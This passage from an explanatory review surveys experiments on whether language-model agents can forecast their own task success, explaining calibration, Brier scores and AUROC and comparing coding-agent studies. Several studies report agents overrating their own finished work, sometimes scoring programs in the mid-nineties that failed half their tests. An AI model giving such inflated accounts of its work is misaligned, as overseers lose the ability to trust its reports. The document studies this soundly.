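# Whether language-model agents can judge task difficulty and their own use of resources

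## What an agent has to judge about itself, and how the judgement is scored

A language-model agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reading their results. Companies use such agents to fix software, answer customers and search through documents. An agent has to decide whether a job is within its ability, what resources to use on it and when to give up, which a chatbot answering a single question never has to do. Researchers who study these decisions want to know how well an agent can assess itself and whether it acts on the assessment.

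Suppose a coding agent receives forty bug reports and has a budget for perhaps fifteen serious attempts. One report describes a misspelt button label, and another describes a crash that happens on one customer's machine about once a week and comes with no log. Before it opens any code, the agent has to estimate whether it can fix each bug and how much the fix would cost, so that it can decide which reports to take. An hour into working on the crash, it has to decide whether to carry on, drop the bug and save the money for the others, or ask a human engineer for the missing log. To make these choices well, the agent has to know its own abilities and budget as well as software, since a stronger model, or the same model with a bigger budget, ought to choose differently.

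The main resource an agent uses is tokens. A token is a unit of text, about three-quarters of an English word. Providers bill for the tokens a model reads and writes, so reading a long log file adds the whole file to the bill, whether or not it helps. A token budget is a limit on the tokens an agent may use on a task or a set of tasks. Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out extended working before it answers. This working also uses tokens.

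The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, instructions and limits. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. In experiments on stopping or asking for help, either part can be responsible for what the agent does. If the harness cuts off every attempt at fifty steps, stopping at step fifty is no evidence of the agent's judgement.

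Most of the experiments on these judgements date from 2025 and 2026. They cover how agents forecast success, decide whether to decline risky work, choose problems under a budget, and estimate token use and running time. They also cover whether agents quit too early or keep going when they are stuck.

### Monitoring and control

The agent with its queue is in much the same position as a student with a reading list and one free evening, a problem psychologists studied first. AI researchers now borrow vocabulary from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), a book chapter on what people know about their own memories. It separates an object level, which does the learning and remembering, from a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level's progress. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which can start, continue or end an action.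 Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

For an agent, monitoring means assessing its own knowledge, progress or chance of success. Control means using that assessment to decide what to attempt, how long to keep trying and when to ask for help.

One result in the chapter shows why it is useful to distinguish monitoring from control. College students studied a list at their own pace, with instructions to stay on each item until they were sure they would recall it. On the test they recalled 49% of the items. They may have felt sure, in which case their monitoring was bad, or they may have felt unsure and moved on anyway, in which case their monitoring was fine and their control was bad. The recall score alone does not show which happened. The same ambiguity arises when a coding agent drops a fixable bug after three steps.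 The right remedy depends on the cause, because better forecasts will not help an agent that ignores the forecasts it already has.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, describes how an agent can show monitoring without control, or control without monitoring. For example, an agent might give itself a one-in-ten chance of fixing a bug and then spend half its budget on it, which is monitoring without control. Another agent might hand every database bug to a human, easy or hard, which is a blanket policy that requires no monitoring. The benchmark adapts a procedure that the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith introduced in 1996, in which people answer a set of questions and then decide whether to volunteer or withhold each answer. The procedure measures how closely those decisions follow the accuracy of the answers. This design is useful because it scores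 a choice, while most studies score only a stated number.

Control can also be external to the model. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a harness that asks a model for a judgement before the model starts on a problem. A learned rule then uses the model's self-assessments to decide whether to stop, try a new approach or combine several attempts. If such a system does better, the self-assessments must have contained useful information, but the improvement doesn't show whether the model would have used that information unprompted.

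### Before, during and after

Judgements also differ in when they are made. Nelson and Narens distinguished prospective judgements, which predict future performance, from retrospective ones, such as confidence in an answer already given. They divided prospective judgements into those made before any studying, which people infer largely from how hard the material looks, and those made once learning is under way. They were somewhat surprised that several of these judgements do not correlate highly with one another, so someone who can predict which items will be hard to learn may still be poor at judging which ones they have learned.

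The coding agent can make a forecast at the same three points. Before it starts, it has only the bug report and perhaps a general sense of what similar bugs tend to involve. Halfway through, it has read the code and watched a few tests fail. Afterwards it has a finished patch, but it may still not know whether the patch is right, because its tests may miss the case the customer cares about. All three forecasts concern the same event, but they rest on different evidence and have different uses. Only the early forecast can prevent a wasted attempt, since by the end a forecast can at best stop a bad patch from going out.

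Much of the AI literature calls all this "metacognition", but uses the word loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Some papers apply the term to any routine in which a model reflects on an answer and revises it; others use the quality of a confidence score as a proxy for metacognition. But a confidence score can be good without reflecting anything about the model itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns lower confidence to questions that look difficult. That may make the model more reliable in practice, but someone who knew nothing about the model could do the same. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest asking three questions of every finding, which are more useful than arguing over whether to call it metacognition: what exactly does the system monitor,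 how do we know, and does the result change what the system does next?

### Scoring a forecast

Nelson and Narens wanted psychologists to treat people's reports about their own minds the way a specialist in optics treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions need measuring. The same approach makes sense for the numbers that agents produce. The most common of these is the success forecast, the probability an agent states that it will complete a task correctly.

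Suppose agents A and B face the same ten tasks and can solve the same four. Agent A forecasts a 0.9 probability of success on each of the four solvable tasks and 0.8 on each of the other six. Agent B forecasts 0.4 for all ten.

The simplest check compares the agent's average forecast with the base rate, the share of tasks it completes. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the base rate, and a negative value means underconfidence. Agent A's forecasts average 0.84 against a base rate of 0.4, so its overconfidence is +0.44. Agent B's is zero. This measure can hide errors that cancel out. An agent that put 0 on the four solvable tasks and two-thirds on the other six would also score zero, even though every forecast would be on the wrong side of 0.5.

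Calibration is stricter. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that events forecast at a given probability should happen that fraction of the time. Of the tasks forecast at 0.7, for example, seven in ten should succeed. Researchers usually measure calibration with a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, take the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. Agent A forecasts 0.9 for 40% of its tasks, which all succeed, and 0.8 for the other 60%, which all fail. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.8, so its error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Agent B has a single bin with no gap, so its error is zero.

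Researchers choose the bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best. Putting agent A's forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 into one wide bin lowers its error from 0.52 to 0.44, although no forecast has changed.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It needs no bins, and a lower score is better. Agent A scores (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.388, and Agent B scores (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24.

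None of these numbers isolates discrimination, the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail, regardless of how high the forecasts are overall. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. Agent A, which looks poor on the earlier numbers, ranks all 24 correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Agent B gives both tasks in every pair the same forecast, so its AUROC is 0.5.

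| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | +0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.388 | 0.24 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If each agent has enough budget for four tasks, Agent A takes the four with its highest forecasts and solves them all. Agent B has no reason to prefer one task to another, so it picks at random and solves 1.6 on average. Its forecasts are useless for choosing tasks, even though it has the better figure on three of the table's four lines.

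The meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score explains how this can happen. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating successes from failures, plus a constant that depends only on the base rate (here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). Agent A's score is 0.388 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.388. It gets the largest credit possible on these tasks, but its calibration penalty is larger. Agent B gets no penalty and no credit, so its score is the constant, 0.24.

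Agent A's fault is also easier to repair. Anyone who knows its record can read its 0.9 as "yes" and its 0.8 as "no", which brings its Brier score down to zero. This correction can't help agent B, because B gives the same number every time. The correction requires past results on similar tasks, and it may fail when the tasks change. It also doesn't improve the agent's ability to judge itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* points out that corrections of this sort reduce the calibration error but leave the model unchanged.

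Ranking matters when an agent must choose between tasks, but calibration also matters when it must decide whether a task is worth doing at all. Suppose an attempt costs one dollar and a success pays two, so that a task is worth taking only if its chance of success exceeds one half. Agent A takes its own forecasts at face value, attempts all ten tasks, spends ten dollars and gets back eight. Agent B declines everything and loses nothing. Nelson and Narens mention a psychology experiment in which people's confidence could be perfectly accurate as a ranking and still consistently too high.

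### From questions to tasks

In 2022, most of this research concerned single questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported that models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. One method showed the model its own proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to that answer being true. The other made the prediction before the model answered. The team sampled 30 answers to each question, calculated the share that were right, and trained the model to predict that share from the question alone. The largest model trained this way reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions.

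The model's forecasts were worse on unfamiliar material. With training on trivia only, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic, but 0.687 for writing short Python functions and 0.624 for school maths word problems, and the calibration was often poor. The Brier score can hide such differences in ranking. It was 0.194 for arithmetic and 0.200 for the word problems, though the model ranked the arithmetic questions very well and the word problems only a little better than chance. As Kadavath and colleagues note, the model failed most of the word problems and gave them low forecasts, which is enough for a respectable Brier score.

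They also tested whether a model was predicting its own knowledge or only how hard a question would be for anyone. They took two models with the same design but different training texts, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them could answer. The first model's average forecast was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. The second model's averages were 0.477 and 0.409. The forecasts therefore carry some information about the particular model, but a gap of five to seven percentage points is small, and the forecasts could easily reflect mostly general difficulty. Results since then have been mixed. Van Duijn and colleagues report that calibration varies with the task and the model, that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, and that models are mostly overconfident when asked to state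 their confidence in words.

In a small 2022 demonstration relevant to agents, Kadavath's team asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The model's forecast of its own success was 18%, and it rose to 78% when the team placed the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in front of the question. An agent would have to find that article itself, so a forecast made at the start depends partly on what the agent will look for and what it will find.

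Predicting success on a multi-step task differs from predicting a correct answer to a factual question mainly because the chance of success can change as the agent works. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent booking a flight. At first the agent does not know the traveller's dates, budget or tolerance for layovers. Low confidence at that point is a reason to ask questions, not to abandon the job, and after a few answers and a database search the agent may be able to book. Other uncertainty comes from outside the model, since a tool may return stale data or a user may change their mind. The agent's own choices also affect its chance of success. A forecast that an agent will fix a bug is incomplete until someone specifies the token budget, the tools and whether the agent may ask for help, because fixing the bug within twenty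 steps is a different event from fixing it within two hundred.

Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step does not, in general, give the probability that the whole task will succeed. By this method, twenty steps at 0.95 each would give a 36% chance of success. Lin and colleagues show the problem with a toy task that has two steps, both of which must succeed, and one toss of a fair coin settles both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails, even though the step forecasts are identical in both versions. Something similar probably holds for the bug, because finding the fault and writing the repair both depend on understanding the same code, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplying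 also assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail, but a coding agent that sees a test fail can try again.

Early measurements suggest that it matters in practice whether a model is judging a single answer or a whole run. Oh and colleagues had two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, handle simulated customer-service cases in retail and telecoms, and averaged the confidence each model stated over the course of a case. The AUROC for predicting success ranged from 0.523 to 0.685. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.864 for trivia, which came from a model specially trained on that kind of question, but 0.523 is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tried a wider range of confidence measures on five models and four sets of tool-using tasks. They found that methods designed for single answers were often still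 useful, though unevenly, and they recommend testing each method on whole runs before relying on it.

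## Forecasting success before, during and after a coding task

Coding agents are convenient subjects for this research because tests can show whether the agent completed the task. Between December 2025 and February 2026, two groups published experiments in which they asked models to forecast success at several points in a coding run. In both, the forecasts were nearly always far too high. The groups got opposite results on whether confidence rises or falls as the agent works. Later in 2026, some of the newest models began to underestimate themselves.

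### Forecasts by an observer

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to software projects. The average solution edits 107 lines across about four files, and an attempt could take roughly 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

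The researchers then had a second agent, running on the same model, forecast whether the first would succeed. Before the run, this observer got the problem description and could look through the project's files and history. During the run, it judged the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the run, it got the finished patch and the altered project. It could read anything but could not run code or make changes.

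These forecasts are not strictly self-assessments, because the forecaster has the same abilities as the worker but did not do the work. The design lets the researchers change what the forecaster sees while keeping the model the same. However, the after-run forecast is made without seeing what happens when the patched program runs, which is probably the evidence a programmer would want most.

| Average forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
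|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| **Tasks actually solved** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

After the run, the observers estimated GPT's success rate at 73% when it was 35%, Gemini's at 77% when it was 22%, and Claude's at 61% when it was 27%. Gemini's forecasts before the run averaged 99%, so they could differ little between easier and harder tasks. The abstract describes overconfidence in all results, but in one exception, Claude's forecasts were ten points too low three quarters of the way through its runs.

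The observers' forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast equal to each model's base rate. GPT solves 35% of such tasks, so answering "35%" every time would give a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better). The GPT observer scored 0.33 before the run and 0.40 after it. For Claude, the constant forecast would score 0.20, and the observer scored 0.34 before and 0.36 after. For Gemini, the constant forecast would score 0.17, and the observer scored 0.77 before and 0.65 after. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the observers the base rates, but reading the project and the patch did not make up for that.

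The forecasts might still have been useful for ranking tasks, as they would be if an agent gave 0.9 to the tasks it went on to solve and 0.8 to the ones it failed. Kaddour and colleagues used AUROC to measure this. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where the paper states them.

| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
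| After the run | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

All these intervals reach down to 0.5, so guessing could have produced any of the results. The forecasts made before the run did slightly better for all three models, even though the observer had less to go on. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern suggestive and note that no single difference is statistically significant. The pattern is weak evidence because, if timing made no difference, all three models would still favor the same timing a quarter of the time. The three also worked on the same 100 tasks, so their results may not be independent. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished patch did not noticeably help.

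One of the tasks suggests how this surprising result could happen. The agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the run, the observer gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the software the browser depends on, without being able to look it up. After seeing the patch, the observer raised its forecast to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues think that a coherent-looking patch shifts attention from the difficulty of the task to how plausible the code looks. They chose the example to make that point, and since the AUROCs are so close together, seeing the patch must have improved the forecast on many other tasks.

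Mid-run forecasts did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, although they were potentially the most valuable forecasts because a supervisor could use them to stop a doomed run early. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and the average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. For Claude, larger drops were weakly associated with success. Its forecasts fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so a supervisor who cancelled the runs with the steepest falls would have tended to cancel good ones.

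Kaddour and colleagues call this doubt uninformative. That description fits GPT, whose AUROC stayed near 0.53 at all three checkpoints, and Claude, whose AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. It may be too strong for Gemini, whose AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but Gemini had only 22 successes, so the rise could easily be noise. There is also a practical problem, because nobody knows when a live run is 25% complete until it ends.

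### Asking for bugs

The observer's instructions also made a difference. In the standard version, the observer reviewed the finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another version, the researchers told the observer to look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving its estimate. They did this because the standard observer tended to note a patch's good features and seldom tried to break it.

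On a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, a one-line patch was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results. The standard reviewer judged that the line matched how the project handled similar identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data and found that a later function would drop the new field. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

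Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt lowered the average after-run forecast from 73% to 61% for GPT, from 77% to 62% for Gemini and from 61% to 47% for Claude. Calibration improved for all three, but because nearly every forecast had been too high, a prompt that simply lowered forecasts for all patches would also have improved it. To find out whether the reviewers had learned anything about the patches, Kaddour and colleagues checked whether forecasts fell further for bad patches than for good ones.

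The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's forecasts by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that failed. GPT became less confident overall but no better at telling the two apart, and its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Platt scaling, a standard way to correct forecasts, lowered them more accurately. It uses past results to fit a smooth curve that turns each stated probability into a more realistic one. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt reduced it only to 0.30.

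The 0.01 is less impressive than it sounds. When forecasts barely separate successes from failures, the fitted curve is nearly flat and moves almost every forecast to the base rate. The resulting forecasts are well calibrated but, like agent B's in the earlier example, almost useless for deciding which patch to trust. Only new information about the patches can improve their ranking.

Gemini and Claude may have become better at distinguishing failed patches from successful ones. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude), so a larger experiment might show no improvement. Claude's 0.64 also only equals its observer's AUROC before the run, when there was no patch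 to read.

The bug-finding review cost about $0.52 per task, against $0.23 for the standard one, but it produced fewer confident mistakes. The share of failed attempts given a 70% or higher chance of success was 45%, compared with 72% under standard review. A company that used the bug-finding review and automatically accepted any patch rated 70% or higher would still have accepted nearly half of the bad ones.

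Asking several models does not make the forecasts reliable either. Before the run, GPT, Gemini and Claude all made the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared forecasts were correct.

### Forecasts by the agent at work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments that involved asking models about their own work. In one, they offered the models paid contracts to accept or decline, and in the other two they asked only for forecasts.

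The simpler of those two used 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers showed each model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a problem and asked it to estimate, without solving the problem, its percentage chance of solving it in one attempt. They warned in the prompt that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake". Separately, each model wrote a solution, which the researchers tested.

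Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning mode off for this experiment. Otherwise a model could have worked out the whole solution in its hidden reasoning before estimating its chance of success, and the estimate would no longer have been a forecast. This makes the experiment somewhat less realistic, since people often use these models with reasoning on, and the researchers list it as a significant limitation.

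Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, but most could still rank the problems better than chance. That result is more reliable than any from the SWE-bench Pro experiment, which had less than a tenth as many tasks. However, solving short Python problems is very different from changing four files in a large project.

Newer and larger models were not generally better at forecasting their own success. Claude models were the exception. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, and AUROC seemed to improve too, though most Claude models still ranked the problems worse than several Llama and GPT models did. Overconfidence would also fall if a model got better at coding but kept giving the same forecasts, so the AUROC trend is better evidence that Claude models were improving at judging their own abilities.

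In the other forecasting experiment, Barkan and colleagues followed agents through longer tasks. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of bugs in software projects, and allowed 70 tool calls per task, which the agents rarely used up. After every tool call, they told the agent how many calls it had made and asked how likely it was to fix the bug with the calls it had left. The agent gave one more forecast after submitting its work. They tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately.

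Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the forecast after submission ranked tasks significantly better than the forecast after the first tool call.

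The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first set those tasks apart. On tasks they would fail, it rose more slowly but kept rising until it was about as high as on the tasks they would solve. The best time to ask a Sonnet model about its chances was therefore fairly early in the run. When they reviewed their answers after submission, several Sonnet models again ranked the tasks significantly better, which suggests that they had useful evidence during the run but made poor use of it in their forecasts.

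The models with reasoning mode on did about as well as the others or worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better, because they thought that training a model to reason also trains it to detect its own mistakes.

There is no human baseline for tasks like these, because paying programmers to make forecasts throughout hundreds of bug fixes would be expensive. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier research using trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models ranked their own answers about as well as people did, or better. Programmers are not known for accurate estimates either, so the overconfidence may not be unique to AI.

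### Why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other

The Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% to 17%, whether or not the run succeeded. Both studies used bugs in real projects and much the same question.

Some of the conflict comes from when the researchers asked for forecasts. When an agent submitted its work before the seventieth tool call, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to the end. Their late averages therefore include many agents that had already judged their work finished. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, every run was still unfinished at the 75% checkpoint. A fairer match for the end of a Sonnet run is the forecast they collected after the run, which for Claude averaged 61%, close to its initial 64%. Over the whole run, one experiment therefore found a rise and the other found little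 change, which is a much milder disagreement. The dip in the middle still needs explaining. It is strange that the same model gave an average of 17% when it saw three quarters of a run and 61% when it saw the finished patch.

The set-up probably causes most of the dip, though Claude may react more strongly than the other models. Barkan's group ran Sonnet models and Kaddour's ran Opus 4.5, but Kaddour's group also saw the forecasts for GPT and Gemini fall by 20 points each between the first checkpoint and the last. Of the ten models that worked under Barkan's set-up, only one became much less overconfident. It would be quite a coincidence if one group had happened to pick three models that become less confident as they work and the other had picked nine that don't.

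The obvious difference in set-up is that one group questioned the agent doing the work and the other questioned an observer. An agent that has spent thirty steps on an approach might be more reluctant than an observer to call it hopeless. But being an observer does not seem to make these models pessimistic, since observers also made the forecasts before and after the run, and those were high. Kaddour and colleagues tested separately, on 25 tasks, whether models favour their own work. GPT's average forecast was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. Both reviewers therefore rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT was in fact the better coder, so its higher forecast for its own patches need not reflect favouritism.

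The prompts also differed in wording. Midway through a run, the observer had to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause of the problem, and whether it showed signs of confusion. Barkan's agents received the rather encouraging information at the start that 70 tool calls were more than the task strictly needed. In the bug-finding results, wording alone shifted the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. But Claude's forecasts fell by 41 points between checkpoints that used the same prompt, so the wording can't be the whole cause.

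Harder tasks could have helped lower the forecasts, since runs on SWE-bench Pro probably contain more failed attempts for an observer to notice. But forecasts for Claude's successful runs fell further than those for its other runs, when they should have fallen less if failed attempts were driving the decline.

The most likely explanation, though still a guess, combines the prompt with what the observer was looking at. The record of an unfinished run accumulates dead ends and failed commands at each checkpoint. An observer looking for signs of confusion will find more of them even in a run that is going well, because debugging mostly consists of failed attempts. The agent doing the work may count the same dead ends as progress, since each one rules something out. The finished patch contains none of them, which would explain why confidence returns. An easy test would be to give a fresh copy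 of the model the record of a Sonnet run, ask for forecasts at the same tool calls with each group's prompt, and compare them with the forecasts Sonnet made at the time.

Mid-run forecasts are also easy to misread. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a score pooled over all the steps of many runs mixes real foresight with the depth of the run and the difficulty of the task. Suppose an agent lowers its forecast by one point at every step, regardless of what happens, and long runs usually fail. Late steps then come mostly from failing runs and carry low forecasts, so the pooled AUROC will be above 0.5 even though the agent gives every task the same forecast at any given step.

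Both groups avoided the crudest form of this problem by scoring each checkpoint separately, but run length can still affect the scores. The halfway point might be step 8 of one attempt and step 40 of another. In Barkan and colleagues' method, the forecasts at the fortieth tool call mix agents that have finished with agents that are still struggling. A forecaster can score fairly well there by telling the two groups apart, which is useful information but could also come from a step counter.

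### Newer models

All the models in these two experiments had successors by late 2026, and most of the later studies are smaller or less direct. The most careful is *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026), which studied agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model forecast its chance of success after reading only the task description, then attempted the task 32 times. The repeated attempts make this a better test than most, because the researchers could compare each forecast with a success rate rather than with a single run, which might succeed or fail by luck.

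The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on two sets of tasks, followed by the approximate average forecast, which is that share plus the overconfidence Suvarna and colleagues report.

| Model | TBLite (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% solved, 86% forecast | 62% solved, 77% forecast |
| Tmax-9B | 55% solved, 77% forecast | 32% solved, 56% forecast |
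| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% solved, 80% forecast | 22% solved, 63% forecast |

All three models were overconfident, GLM-5.2 by 13 and 15 points and the small models by 22 to 41. Suvarna and colleagues stress how unreliable the small models' forecasts are. But each model lowered its forecasts on the harder tasks by almost as much as its success rate fell, so the models could tell from the descriptions alone that these tasks were harder.

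GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score, 0.21 on the easier set, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But a constant forecast of 73% would have done at least as well, scoring 0.20 or better.

Two of the tasks show how judging a task differs from judging one's own ability to do it. On one, which involved a tool called MLflow, Qwen forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. Each forecast seems to have reflected the model's own ability. On the other, which involved logging in over a network, both models forecast 88%. GLM succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did, so Qwen's forecast fit GLM's results much better than its own.

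Suvarna and colleagues also tested how well models judge finished attempts. They gave each model 32 attempts at the same task, all by Qwen, and had it score them and pick the one most likely to have passed. On the easier set, a random pick would pass 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. Qwen's picks passed 54% of the time, Tmax's 55% and GLM's 65%. Because every attempt was at the same task, a model could not do well just by recognising easy tasks, so GLM's scores must have reflected something in the attempts themselves.

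This result looks better than the near-chance reviews of SWE-bench Pro patches. The reason may be that a record of terminal work contains error messages and test output, whereas Kaddour's reviewers had a patch they could not run. The small models made poor use of the same records. On the MLflow task, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded.

In an August 2026 study of agents' sense of time, researchers also had the agents grade their own work. The agents had to rebuild existing programs from a compiled copy and its documentation and score the result from 0 to 100. The researchers compared that score with the percentage of hidden tests the rebuilt program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. Of their successors, GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-nineties for a program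 that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. For example, it gave itself 86 for each of two programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of their tests.

The researchers asked the older and newer models different questions. The older pair had to print a score at the end of the job, "estimated from your own sense of effort", which could mean how well the work went or how hard the agent tried. The newer pair finished the job and then received a separate message asking how well they had done. A person asked that by a boss may suspect that something is wrong, and a model trained on human writing might react the same way. The wording can't be the full explanation, because Sol got the same message and still overrated itself. Asking the same model both questions would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the model.

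Better coding alone can also explain a model's switch from overconfidence to underconfidence, with no change in its ability to judge its own work. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average, GPT-5.5 passed 61%, Sol 82% and Opus 5 97%. If all four had predicted 85% every time, Opus 4.8 would have overrated itself by 20 points, GPT-5.5 by 24 and Sol by 3, while Opus 5 would have underrated itself by 12. The actual errors were close to these. Opus 5 also had little room to overrate itself, because its average was only three points below the maximum.

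The agents' estimates of their own scores did vary. When Opus 5 and Sol tried to rebuild PHP, a large programming-language system, both could tell it had gone badly and gave themselves about 70, but their programs had passed only 7% and 14.5% of the tests. They had lowered their estimates only a small part of the way towards the true scores. The Qwen and Tmax forecasts similarly dropped for harder tasks but stayed well above the actual results.

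A related experiment hints at where such a fixed self-image could come from. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, a 5 December post that he labels "quick experimental results", Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, gave themselves similar scores. Without a system prompt identifying them, the models could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version.

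Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes happened because a model worked out when its training data ended and inferred that it was newer than it had thought. Variengien suspects that the models' beliefs about themselves come largely from what people wrote about earlier models, and that the enormous number of hard tasks they solve in training has little effect on those beliefs.

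If he is right, a model released in 2026 has learned a description of AI that is a year or two out of date. That would lead it to underrate its general ability, but it could still overrate a particular patch because the code looks right. Since an agent has little memory of its own record, an easy improvement would be for the harness to include that record in the instructions, for example by stating that this model, with these tools, has solved 35% of similar tasks. The agent would then start from roughly the right estimate and would only have to judge how this bug differs from the others.

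## Taking or declining risky work

An agent given its past results must still use them when choosing what to attempt. In the second of their three experiments, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of paid coding jobs, charged them for failures and kept the earlier results in view. Some models became much choosier, while others kept accepting jobs almost as before. The difference matters for safety because an agent that knows when it will fail makes fewer serious mistakes but is also more capable if someone misuses it.

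### Nine jobs in a row

Each run gave the model nine short Python problems from BigCodeBench, one at a time. For each problem, the model stated its percentage chance of solving it in a single attempt, then accepted or declined the job. If it accepted, it wrote the code, earning a dollar if the code passed every test and losing a dollar otherwise. Declining cost nothing. All earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the conversation, along with the running total, but the model was never shown how it would have done on jobs it declined. As in the simpler forecasting experiment, the researchers switched reasoning mode off.

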